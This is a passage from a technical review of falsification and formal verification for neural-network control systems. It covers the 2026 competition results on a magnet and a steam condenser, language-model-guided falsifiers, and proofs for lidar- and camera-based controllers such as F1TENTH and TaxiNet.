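Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of the older toolbox S-TaLiRo, offers two methods. ConBO-LS uses Bayesian optimisation. It starts with 100 samples and fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untried inputs and the uncertainty of each prediction. Each further simulation tests an input for which the predicted robustness is low or the prediction is very uncertain. Part-X divides the space of inputs into regions, uses similar statistical models to estimate whether each region contains violations, and keeps dividing the undecided ones. It also estimates what share of all inputs violates the property.

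ForeSee addresses the scale problem by calculating robustness only for selected parts of the formula and treating the rest as simply true or false, so it never compares an engine speed with a car speed. It selects the parts with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries different branches of the formula and runs more simulations on those that have given better results. A numerical optimiser then looks for an input that violates the selected part.

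Several tools build a surrogate, a fast imitation of the system. ARIsTEO is designed for models that take hours to simulate once. It runs the real model, fits a surrogate in which each output is a weighted sum of a few earlier outputs and inputs, and searches the surrogate for a violation. It replays the violation on the real model. If the real run satisfies the property, ARIsTEO uses that run to improve the surrogate. FlexiFal's surrogate is a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in a predicted robustness. FlexiFal picks new inputs from the branch with the lowest prediction.

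FReaK, which took part in 2025 but not in 2026, uses reachability analysis in its search. Its surrogate model is linear in a set of transformed variables, so FReaK can compute the model's reachable set and use an integer program to find the least robust run in it.

FalCAuN reduces inputs and outputs to a few levels and learns an automaton, a machine that moves between discrete states. A model checker, a separate program, then searches the automaton for a violation. For the condenser, FalCAuN allows only three input values, and the input can change once a second. FalCAuN observes the system only at intervals, so some of the violations it reports are not real.

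CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make the system violate its requirement. The network chooses the input piece by piece during the run, and its reward depends on how much the system's latest behaviour contributes to a violation. ATheNA's developers reverse-engineered each model and wrote a scoring function for it by hand. The tool averages this score with the robustness. The eighth tool, GLLMPro, uses a language model to generate the next input.

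### Two neural controllers and four requirements

Most models in the falsification category have conventional controllers. Besides the gearbox, they include an engine's fuel control, a pacemaker, a line of five cars and an F-16 fighter that must avoid hitting the ground. Some synthetic models also imitate signals without representing a machine. Only two models, the steam condenser and a magnet that floats above a coil, have neural controllers, and both were already in *2019 ARCH.Category Report Falsification* (2019).

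The magnet's controller adjusts the current in the coil to bring the magnet to a reference position between 1 and 3, which may change during the 40-second run. This type of controller is called NARMA-L2. Its network is trained to predict the magnet's position as the sum of two terms, one independent of the current and one proportional to it. The controller then solves for the current that would produce the reference position.

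The requirement, called NN, is that after a change the magnet settles soon enough:

G[1,37] (|Pos − Ref| > 0.005 + β·Ref → F[0,2] G[0,1] |Pos − Ref| < 0.005 + β·Ref), with β = 0.03.

If the magnet is outside its tolerance at any time between 1 and 37 seconds, it must begin a full second within the tolerance no more than 2 seconds later. The tolerance is 0.065 for a reference of 2. A second version sets β to 0.04, which widens the tolerance to 0.085. This is easier for the controller to meet, so violations should be rarer.

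A third requirement, NNx, limits the reference to between 1.95 and 2.05. The magnet must rise above 3.2 at some point in the first second, stay between 1.75 and 2.25 for half a second starting between 1 and 1.5 seconds, and stay between 1.825 and 2.175 from 2 to 3 seconds. A violation of NNx is not necessarily a fault, because the first condition requires the magnet to overshoot its target. A controller that brought the magnet smoothly to 2 would violate it.

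The condenser's controller is a recurrent network. Its requirement, SC, is the pressure limit from the worked example. The input may vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, which is within 0.25% of 4.

The competition has two sets of rules for inputs. The first lets participants choose the form of the signal, although jumps in the magnet's reference must be at least 3 seconds apart. The second fixes the form. The magnet's reference has three constant segments, so an input is three numbers, and the condenser's input has 20 segments.

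### The 2026 results

Each tool gets ten runs per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. ConBO-LS uses only 1,500 simulations for all of a model's requirements together. The table shows how many of the ten runs found a violation and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations the successful runs needed. A dash means no result. The Ψ-TaLiRo figures for ConBO-LS are carried over from 2025.

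| Tool | NN, free form | NN, three segments | β = 0.04, free form | β = 0.04, three segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 10 (39) | 10 (277) | — | — |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25) | 10 (129) | 0 | 4 (358) |
| ATheNA | 10 (198) | 10 (53) | 0 | 1 (305) |
| ForeSee | 10 (73) | 10 (127) | 9 (326) | 5 (809) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, ConBO-LS | 10 (367) | 10 (76) | 0 | 0 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, Part-X | 10 (15) | 10 (146) | — | — |
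| GLLMPro | — | 10 (158) | — | 10 (170) |

The mean simulation counts leave out failed runs, which makes tools that often fail look better. ARIsTEO's mean of 25 simulations for NN, for example, comes from only three successful runs. The competition's independent checker did not confirm the violations that ARIsTEO and ATheNA reported for the magnet.

NN is an easy problem, since random search found a violation in all ten runs under both sets of rules. With free-form inputs, it needed fewer simulations than ATheNA, ForeSee and ConBO-LS. Success on NN is therefore not evidence that a tool's search strategy works. With three segments, most tools beat random search. The reference then changes only twice after the start, compared with up to 13 times when jumps may be 3 seconds apart, so a random input probably has fewer chances to make the controller fail.

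Raising 0.03 to 0.04 makes the problem much harder, although the magnet, the network and the formula's structure stay the same and the tolerance grows by only about 30%. With free-form inputs, ForeSee still succeeded in nine runs, but ARIsTEO, ATheNA and ConBO-LS failed in every run. The difficulty of a falsification benchmark can thus depend mostly on the limit its author chose, and the size of the network is a poor guide to it.

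The competition does not seem to have tested random search with β = 0.04, though the result would be useful. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) lists the figure as unavailable in its copy of the 2024 results. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report zero successes, but they may have misread an empty cell.

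Kötz and colleagues tested their own tool, FalConN, on the magnet alone. It trains a small network to predict how fast the magnet's state changes, converts the network into a formula, and uses that formula to optimise the input. FalConN found a violation of NN in all ten runs after an average of 3 simulations, and of the version with β = 0.04 after 2.4. These numbers are not comparable with those in the table, because FalConN could choose a new reference every 0.2 seconds, while the competition keeps jumps at least 3 seconds apart. FalConN's counterexamples change the reference so often that the magnet has no time to settle. The competition rules out such inputs, presumably because no controller could follow them.

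On NNx, none of the tools that reported 2026 results for free-form inputs found a violation. When inputs were restricted to three segments, ARIsTEO, ATheNA and ConBO-LS found a violation in every run, and random search did so in eight of ten. Fixing the form shrinks the search space, which in this case evidently still contains many violations.

No tool violated SC, the condenser requirement, in 2026 under either set of rules, but only because FReaK did not take part. In 2025, FReaK found a violation in all ten of its runs, after 45 simulations on average, according to the results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reproduce.

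Part-X's estimates cannot settle such cases either. For the condenser, it estimates that no free-form inputs and at most 0.003% of fixed-form inputs violate the requirement. But it also gave a range of zero to zero for a requirement on the line of cars, even though its own search had found violations in nine of ten runs. Violations can evidently be so rare that the estimate rounds to zero. For NN with free-form inputs, it estimates that between 48 and 88% of inputs violate the requirement. At such a rate, even random guesses should succeed at the first or second attempt, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 simulations its own search needed on average. Khandait and colleagues report the estimates without analysing them in depth.

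### Language models as falsifiers

A numerical optimiser has no information about the system before its first simulation. A language model can use the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed" to guess that full throttle without braking will break a speed limit. On AT1, random search found no violation in ten runs of 1,500 simulations, although a driver would probably try the successful input first. GLLMPro, which uses a language model, found a violation with its first simulation in every run.

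GLLMPro used OpenAI's GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. The prompt contains the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of the inputs tried so far. The model returns up to eight new candidates, and the tool discards any that break the rules or repeat an earlier attempt, then simulates the rest. On the magnet with β = 0.04, GLLMPro was the only tool to succeed in all ten runs with three segments, and it needed hardly more simulations than it did for NN.

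LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, prompts the language model for one input at a time and gives it more feedback. The prompt lists the last ten attempts with their robustness, the values of the output signals, and the "critical time", the moment that determined the robustness because the run was then closest to a violation. For the near miss on AT1, the prompt shows that the score comes from a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds.

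With GPT-5 mini at high reasoning effort, LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 entrants. On six of them, every run succeeded on the first simulation. Each run was limited to 100 simulations to save money, so LLM-Falsifier's success rates may be understated relative to those of tools allowed 1,500.

To find out what helps the model, they removed information from the prompt and repeated the tests with the smaller GPT-5 nano. With numbers instead of names for the inputs and no requirement in the prompt, the model needed 25 simulations on average for AT1 and failed in one of ten runs. With the names and the requirement, it always succeeded, after 1.4 simulations on average. The output values and the critical time made a larger difference on harder gearbox requirements, reducing the average from 34 simulations to 10 on the one that links engine speed and car speed.

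The results for neural controllers are much weaker. LLM-Falsifier violated NN in one run of ten, and it never violated the version with β = 0.04 or the condenser's requirement. The 100-simulation cap explains part of this, since GLLMPro needed 158 simulations on average for NN, even though it had only three numbers to choose. But it is also hard to tell from the words "reference" and "position" which sequence of positions will keep the magnet from settling. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues observe that the method works best when the names clearly hint at cause and effect.

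NNx is the exception, because LLM-Falsifier violated it with the first simulation in every run. GPT-5 nano did the same with a prompt that contained neither names nor the requirement, so knowledge of magnets can't be the reason. The models may have started with a plain input, such as a constant reference, that happens to violate NNx. But ConBO-LS failed to violate NNx in all ten runs with free-form inputs, even though LLM-Falsifier is built on the same toolbox, so a difference between the two set-ups may also explain the result.

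The language models may also have seen descriptions of successful inputs in their training data, because the gearbox model dates from 2015 and researchers have published many results on it since. The test without names suggests that recognition doesn't fully explain the results, but it may still have helped, since the prompts that did best kept the original names. New benchmark models with unpublished requirements would give a cleaner comparison.

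Running fewer simulations also doesn't necessarily save time. On the gearbox, each turn of the loop took GPT-5 mini about 82 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds for a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, at low effort. The method is useful mainly when a single simulation is slow or expensive.

### The same plants with conventional and neural controllers

The competition includes only two neural controllers, so it gives little evidence about whether such controllers are harder to falsify than conventional ones. Song and colleagues made this comparison possible in 2022 with *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, a benchmark that includes controllers trained by reinforcement learning for plants that also have a conventional one. In the same year, Zhang and colleagues presented FalsifAI, a falsification method for systems with neural controllers that guides the search with coverage criteria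 as well as robustness. Such criteria measure how much of a network's internal behaviour the tests have exercised, for instance which neurons have become active, and FalsifAI's versions also take into account how this changes over time. Using coverage is meant to help find faults in parts of the network that a search guided by robustness alone would never activate.

Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, drew on the benchmark by Song and colleagues for eight systems:

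- adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and automatic parking
- an engine's fuel control
- a wind turbine
- a steam condenser
- a chemical reactor
- a rocket landing

Each exists in two versions, one controlled by a network trained by reinforcement learning and the other by a conventional controller, such as model predictive control or a PID controller (which reacts to the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change).

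The paper first compares the structure of the models, which are built from connected blocks in the modelling software Simulink. In six of the eight systems, the neural version had more blocks. The lane-keeping system is a clear exception, with 210 blocks in the neural version and 604 in the conventional one. The paper puts the average increase in functionally relevant blocks at 25.7%, but the averages in its table, 116.5 and 141.5, give 21%. Block count is also a questionable measure of complexity, because a single block can contain an entire neural network.

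Yusuf and Gaaloul then ran S-TaLiRo on the eight requirements of the fuel control, the wind turbine and the condenser, allowing 30 runs of up to 300 simulations for each requirement. On average, 26 of the 30 runs found a violation with the conventional controllers and 18 with the neural ones. According to the paper's text, S-TaLiRo found violations of seven requirements with the conventional controllers and five with the neural ones, but a table lists eight and six.

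For the condenser, they tested four neural controllers, each trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Condenser controller | Runs with a violation, of 30 | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional (PID) | 30 | 0.2 |
| Neural, A2C | 29 | 70 |
| Neural, DDPG | 26 | 59 |
| Neural, TD3 | 25 | 80 |
| Neural, PPO | 24 | 86 |

Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that neural controllers make falsification less effective and that they trade reliability for adaptability. The data fit at least as well with the neural controllers being better at keeping the pressure within its limits, which would leave fewer violations for a search to find. The average of 0.2 seconds for the PID controller suggests that almost any input makes it fail. The longer times for the neural versions may reflect more simulations, slower simulations, or both, and the paper doesn't separate these. Estimating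 how often each controller fails on a large number of random inputs would show whether the search or the controller accounts for the difference.

The pressure requirement in this experiment is the same as SC in the competition. With a fifth of the competition's simulation budget, S-TaLiRo found violations in at least 24 of 30 runs for every controller tested, while none of the 2026 entrants found one for the competition's recurrent network. If the input ranges were the same, which the paper does not state, the recurrent network must be considerably better at holding the pressure than any of the other five controllers.

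### Differences from the reachability suite

The two sets of benchmarks differ most basically in what they vary. The reachability suite nearly always varies the starting state and gives the system no external input after that. In the falsification category, most models start from a fixed state and receive an input signal throughout the run, such as the magnet's reference or the driver's throttle. (The F-16 is an exception, because only its initial orientation varies.) Success on one suite is therefore weak evidence of success on the other, even for similar machines.

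The falsification models are larger than the reachability benchmarks in some respects. The F-16 model has 16 continuous variables, whereas no plant in the reachability suite has more than 12. The F-16's controller also switches between several flight modes, which none of the twelve reachability benchmarks include. The wind turbine that Yusuf and Gaaloul tested has to meet its requirements for 630 seconds, while the longest horizon in the reachability suite is 40 seconds. It is unclear whether the networks are also larger, because Khandait and colleagues don't give the sizes of the magnet and condenser controllers.

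The number of variables also matters less to a falsification tool, because it searches the space of inputs. With three segments, the magnet's input has three dimensions, however complicated the magnet or its network is. Each simulation does take longer with a larger model.

The falsification models are mostly Simulink files, which a tool can run without analyzing their contents. They may contain switches, lookup tables, delays or a recurrent network, none of which appear in the reachability suite.

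The requirements are also richer, and they come as STL formulas, while participants in the reachability category receive theirs as plain text. The most complex properties in that category require the system to reach a goal and stay there, or to reach it while avoiding an obstacle. The NN requirement nests three time operators. Whenever the system is outside the tolerance during a 36-second window, it must return within two seconds and then stay inside for a full second. A simulation produces a single trajectory, so checking this takes only a few minima and maxima. A reachability tool would have to prove it for a whole set of runs that leave the tolerance and return to it at different times, but a sequence of reachable sets doesn't record which states at different moments belong to the same run.

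## Controllers that read lidar or camera images

Every controller in the reachability suite receives the exact state of the system it controls, or a few numbers calculated from that state. A controller in a real vehicle has to rely on sensor readings. A lidar scanner, which measures distances with laser beams, can return more than a thousand numbers per reading, and even a modest colour image contains over 200,000.

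The size of the input is only part of the difficulty. The property still concerns the state (the car must not come too close to the wall), so a tool also needs to know which measurements each state can produce. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, write one control step as

x(k+1) = D(x(k), C(P(x(k), e(k)))).

Here P stands for perception, which turns the state x and the environment e (the lighting, the weather, other objects) into a measurement. C is the controller, and D is the plant's motion until the next reading. P follows from geometry for a lidar in a bare hallway, but nobody can write it down for a camera. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method exists for describing the range of images a system might encounter. Some researchers have calculated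 images from the geometry of the camera and the scene, but according to Cai and colleagues, this doesn't work for complex scenes.

### A racing car with lidar

F1TENTH, or F1/10, is a competition for small autonomous racing cars. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, used one of these cars to find out how many lidar rays a verification tool can cope with. They kept the throttle constant, so the network only steers. The plant has four state variables, the position (x, y), the speed v and the heading θ:

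x' = v cos θ, y' = v sin θ, v' = 1.633 · (2.4 − v), θ' = v · tan δ / 0.45,

where δ is the steering angle. The car approaches its top speed of 2.4 metres per second within a few seconds. The track is a square of hallways with right-angled turns.

A full scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart, with a range of 5 metres. If a wall is at distance d and a ray points at an angle φ away from the perpendicular to that wall, the scanner measures

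y = d / cos φ.

The distance d follows from the car's position and φ from its heading, so every reading is a function of the state. The formula is short, but its value is hard to bound tightly when a ray runs almost parallel to a wall. If the wall is 0.75 metres away and the heading is uncertain by one degree in either direction, the reading for a ray pointing straight at the wall varies by about a tenth of a millimetre. For a ray 80 degrees from the perpendicular, the reading can lie anywhere between 3.93 and 4.79 metres.

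A ray that just misses the inside corner of a turn hits a wall farther away, so its reading jumps. If the computed set includes both states where the ray hits the near wall and states where it hits the far one, the tool has to follow the two cases separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. The car earned 10 points for every step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. On straight stretches it also lost points for large steering angles, which was meant to make the steering smoother and easier to verify. The networks have two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh neurons and take 21, 41 or 61 of the rays as input. The property requires the car to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, or 70 control steps, which takes it through the first turn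 and roughly to the middle of the next hallway. The property must hold for every starting position within a strip 20 centimetres wide.

Verisig, which rewrites a network as differential equations, was the only tool in which the researchers could encode the switching between walls. They split the strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide. If verification failed at that width, they tried 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres. With 21 rays, Verisig proved the property for seven of twelve controllers. For four others it had no result after ten hours at the smallest width, and it crashed on the last one. With 41 rays, it proved the property for 98 of 100 pieces for one controller, leaving a small part of the strip unverified. It failed to verify the other controller with 41 rays and both controllers with 61 rays.

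With 21 rays, an average piece took between one and 2.4 hours to verify. Each controller needed 42 to 115 hours of computing in total, which Ivanov and colleagues spread over a machine with 80 cores. Analysing the network took only 5 to 12 percent of that time. The car's motion and the lidar model took the rest, so a faster network verifier alone would have saved little time. The wider networks weren't slower to verify, and the quickest of the seven proofs was for a controller with 128 neurons per layer. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a large network with smooth behaviour can be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

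### The same controllers on a real car

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the car through a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. The hallway had reflective surfaces, which can deflect a laser beam so that the scanner reports no obstacle in that direction. Each of the twelve controllers with 21 rays made ten runs with most of these surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallway. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall within 7 seconds, which is less strict than the 0.3-metre clearance in the proof.

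| Training, neurons per layer | Verisig's result | Safe runs of 10, surfaces covered | Safe runs of 10, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | verified | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG, 64 | verified | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 64 | unfinished | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 | unfinished | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 128 | unfinished | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 128 | unfinished | 9 | 0 |
| TD3, 64 | verified | 8 | 9 |
| TD3, 64 | verified | 10 | 9 |
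| TD3, 64 | verified | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 | verified | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 | verified | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 128 | tool crashed | 9 | 9 |

With the surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes to lidar faults that the covers did not eliminate. The verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the others in 45 of 50 (90%), which doesn't support the paper's claim that verification correlated strongly with safe performance in this setting. The runs do support the claim that the lidar model is fairly accurate as long as nothing reflects the beams.

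In the unmodified hallway, only 76 of 120 runs were safe. Two verified controllers crashed in 18 of their 20 runs, while two unverified ones trained with the same algorithm were safe in 16 of 20. The training algorithm predicted safety much better than the verification result did, with 54 safe runs of 60 for TD3 and 22 of 60 for DDPG. The width of the pieces may also have predicted safety. The five controllers that Verisig could verify with 0.5-centimetre pieces were each safe in nine of ten runs, and the two that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces did badly. Ivanov and colleagues take the need for small pieces as a sign that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input. But those five controllers were all trained with TD3 and the other two with DDPG, so the data can't show whether the difference comes from this sensitivity or from the training algorithm.

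The reflections can be simulated by randomly dropping lidar rays. With five rays missing around the turn, two DDPG controllers were safe in 24% and 51% of simulated runs, and two TD3 controllers in 75% and 83%. On the real car, the same four controllers were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs, respectively. Ivanov and colleagues still could not train a network that coped with the missing rays. A proof that allowed for them would also be much harder, because if any five of the 21 rays can fail, each reading has 20,349 possible combinations of missing rays. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same car and models the reflections as adversarial noise added to an ideal scan.

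### TaxiNet in a flight simulator

Researchers have analysed TaxiNet in more ways than any other camera-based system discussed here. It is an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway or runway. It takes an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the cross-track error (the distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft and the centreline). A conventional controller then calculates the steering angle from these two numbers.

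Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for failures with a toolkit called VerifAI. The flight simulator X-Plane supplied the images and the aircraft's motion. Boeing's requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Since many test runs started up to 8 metres away, the team gave the aircraft ten seconds to get there:

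F[0,10] G (cross-track error ≤ 1.5).

Each run lasted 30 seconds. The search varied six quantities: the aircraft's two position coordinates, its heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. Varying these rather than individual pixels keeps the search space small, and every failure found corresponds to a situation that could plausibly occur.

Random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. When the team repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, all of them succeeded, so the fault was in the perception, not the steering.

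Some causes of TaxiNet's poor performance were easy to guess, such as dim light in the early morning and an intersection about 1,450 metres down the runway, where the markings disappear. But TaxiNet also did badly on clear afternoons, when the runway was easy to see. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations vanished.

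They then retrained the network on new images, with training sets of the same size as before:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images of the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

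The last version did better than the other two retrained versions near the intersection but worse on the rest of the runway. Adding images of known failures could also lower the success rate. When the team enlarged the training set of the version with an 82% success rate by a fifth, using images of the intersection, its success rate fell to 73%. Adding the same number of ordinary images instead raised it to 85%. Fremont and colleagues say that a failure rate of 14% is not good enough for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

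### A generative network in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network to get a proof. This generator draws an image of the runway from the cross-track error p, the heading error θ and two latent variables, z₁ and z₂. The latent variables account for differences between images with the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Katz and colleagues trained the generator as a conditional generative adversarial network, in which it learns to produce images that another network cannot distinguish from the training images.

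They worked with a smaller network for the same taxiing task, whose input is a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. Connecting the generator to this network gives a single network that reads only p, θ, z₁ and z₂. Tools built for controllers that receive the state can analyse it. The steering angle in degrees is

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂,

where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates. An aircraft that is 5 metres off the centreline and points straight ahead should therefore steer by 3.7 degrees.

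Katz and colleagues divided each of the two state variables into 128 intervals, which gave 16,384 cells. For each cell, a network verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any allowed values of z₁ and z₂ could produce. They used these angles and the equations of motion to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach in one step.

The analysis guaranteed that the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centreline from any starting position on the runway, provided its initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the centre after 16 seconds and then stops changing, so the aircraft stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, and many of those are probably real failures. For example, an aircraft 9 metres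 from the centre, pointing 20 degrees outwards and moving at 5 metres per second, drifts sideways at 1.7 metres per second. The controller initially turns it back at about 16 degrees per second, which is too slow to keep it from crossing the edge.

The verifier could handle only simple ReLU networks, so Katz and colleagues first trained a larger image generator and then trained a network with four layers of 256 neurons to copy it. When they trained the small network directly against the adversary, its images showed only the stretches of runway between the dashes. They also restricted z₁ and z₂ to values between −0.8 and 0.8, because values near the original limits of −1 and 1 often gave images with visible defects. The proof therefore excludes 36% of the latent space.

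### Several steps at once, and emergency braking

Cai and colleagues explain that Katz and colleagues' method enlarges the reachable set in two ways. Within a step, it stores only the range of steering angles for each cell, so it loses the relation between state and command, as interval arithmetic did in the worked example on reachability. After each step, it rounds the set up to whole cells. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the exact set after two steps would fit into fewer than three cells, but the older method marks nine.

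To reduce the error within a step, they attach the equations of motion to the network as one more layer and let a verifier such as α,β-CROWN bound the next state directly. This fails if the verifier's bound on the steering angle is wide enough to reach 90 degrees, because the steering equation contains the tangent of that angle and the bound on the tangent becomes infinite. For moderately sized ReLU networks, they can instead use star sets for the network and enclose the motion separately. Star sets keep the exact relation between state and steering angle.

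They unroll the loop to round less often, chaining several copies of the generator, controller and motion into one long network and rounding only at its end. CLIPPER and FABRIC do something similar for controllers that receive the state. With images, each step adds another generator with its own latent variables, so unrolling soon takes a lot of computation.

On the taxiing system, the older method's final reachable set was 2.75 times the size of the one Cai and colleagues computed. They also analysed an emergency braking system whose networks include convolutional and transformer layers, both common in modern image processing. They describe this as the first attempt at reachability analysis of a closed loop with such layers. The braking system's image generator produces 24 times as many values as the taxiing system's, which would be 3,072 if the taxiing system uses the same 128-pixel images.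 The older method could not prove any state of the braking system safe, while the new one made a set-based safety analysis possible.

These analyses let the latent variables take any allowed value at every step, regardless of their values at the step before. This suits the dashes of a centreline, which come and go as the aircraft moves. It is too pessimistic for lighting or weather, because a proof would have to cover light that switches between noon and dusk from one image to the next. An aircraft that is safe in both kinds of light can therefore still fail the analysis.

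### Error rates instead of images

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, left out the images altogether. They analysed a version of TaxiNet with 24 layers that reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. A generator for images of this size would be far beyond the verifiers described above. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead measured how often the network was wrong on 11,108 images from Boeing, after sorting its estimates into five positions and three headings. The results for the heading were:

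| True heading | Estimated as straight | Estimated as left | Estimated as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They put these frequencies into a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state at random with fixed probabilities. At each step, the model draws an estimate of position and heading, the controller reacts to it, and the aircraft moves to another combination of position and heading. PRISM, a program that analyses such models, then calculates the probability that the aircraft ever gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The size of the model doesn't depend on the size of the image or the network, and a query with a horizon of 30 took less than 0.1 seconds.

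The published model is small enough to work out the first moves by hand. An aircraft on the centreline that points straight ahead should continue straight. Because of perception errors, the probability that it does so is only 61%, with a 27% probability of turning right and 12% of turning left. If it turns right, then misjudges the situation and turns right again, it exceeds the 35-degree heading limit in the model. The probability of breaking this limit within two moves is about 1%. This is not an estimate of the risk to a real aircraft, because the model has only three headings and a single turn moves the aircraft from one to the next.

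Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks the activity of certain neurons while the system runs. If the pattern resembles one that led to errors on earlier test images, the system discards the image and takes another. It stops after rejecting ten images in a row. The guard accepted 82.1% of the images, and on these the network's accuracy was 76% for the heading and 66% for the position, compared with 70% and 62% without the guard. In the two-move calculation, this lowers the chance of breaking the heading limit from about 1% to 0.4%.

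All of this assumes that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change over time. The model also draws the error at each step independently of the last. The shadows that Fremont and colleagues found make this independence doubtful, because a shadow that misleads the network in one image will still be there in the next. The same doubt applies to the guard. If each image failed the check independently with a probability of 17.9%, the probability of ten failures in a row would be about three in 100 million. If the same shadow stays in view, ten failures in a row could be far more likely.

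The error frequencies are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the results. This was much slower, and they could not get beyond a horizon of 4 within two hours.

They proposed combining proofs for different conditions as a next step. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) does this by dividing a run into scenarios, such as 20 steps in bright light and 20 in the dark, and combining their analyses to cover changes from one scenario to another. It also applies this approach to a simulated F1TENTH car with 21 lidar rays, treating each segment of the track as a scenario. The car's network estimates its position on a grid and doesn't steer directly.

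### Bounded errors and Hamilton-Jacobi analysis

A probability says little about what happens if every error goes the wrong way. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, therefore assume only that the estimate differs from the true state by an error e within fixed limits. The closed loop becomes

x' = f(x, π(x + e)),

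where π is the controller. The error may change at any moment, and the analysis looks for the worst way in which it could.

Let l(x) be the margin to failure, which for the taxiing aircraft can be 10 − |p|, the distance to the edge of the runway. The value of a state at time t is the smallest margin the aircraft will have from then until the end of the horizon T if the errors are as harmful as possible:

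V(x, t) = min over all error signals e(·) and all times τ from t to T of l(x(τ)).

If V is positive, no permitted errors can make the aircraft leave the runway. V equals l at the final time, and the Hamilton-Jacobi equation describes how V changes as time runs backwards. A solver computes V on a grid of states. At each grid point and each moment, it must find the error that reduces V fastest. For a simple steering law, a formula gives this error exactly. For a neural controller, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the commands the network could issue for any permitted error, which keeps the method sound but makes it less precise.

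The analysis of the taxiing aircraft used the same steering law as Katz and colleagues, with angles in radians. Its error limits came from the network's errors on simulated runway images and were widened step by step to cover more of those errors. An aircraft that starts on the centreline pointing straight ahead is provably safe for 20 seconds with limits that cover 99.68% of the errors, but not with limits that cover 99.7%. Each computation took at most two seconds.

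The 99.68% coverage applies to each estimate, and the network makes a new estimate for every image. If it processed ten images per second and the errors were independent, at least one of the 200 errors in a run would have a 47% chance of falling outside the limits. However, a single large error need not cause a failure, and the proof allows all the other errors to be as harmful as possible throughout the run. Lin and colleagues also used the method to choose better values for the two numbers in the steering law, which made the aircraft safe at 99.7%.

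In their other case study, a neural network drives a lunar rover, having learned to imitate a model predictive controller that steers around obstacles. The rover estimates its position from camera images, and in the dark its error limits grow by 0.1 metres per second for each coordinate and 0.02 radians per second for the heading. Turning on the headlights resets these limits to zero but uses energy. Lin and colleagues calculated for each state how long the rover can safely drive without light, and turned this into a rule for switching on the headlights. The rule switches them on slightly earlier for the network than for the original controller.

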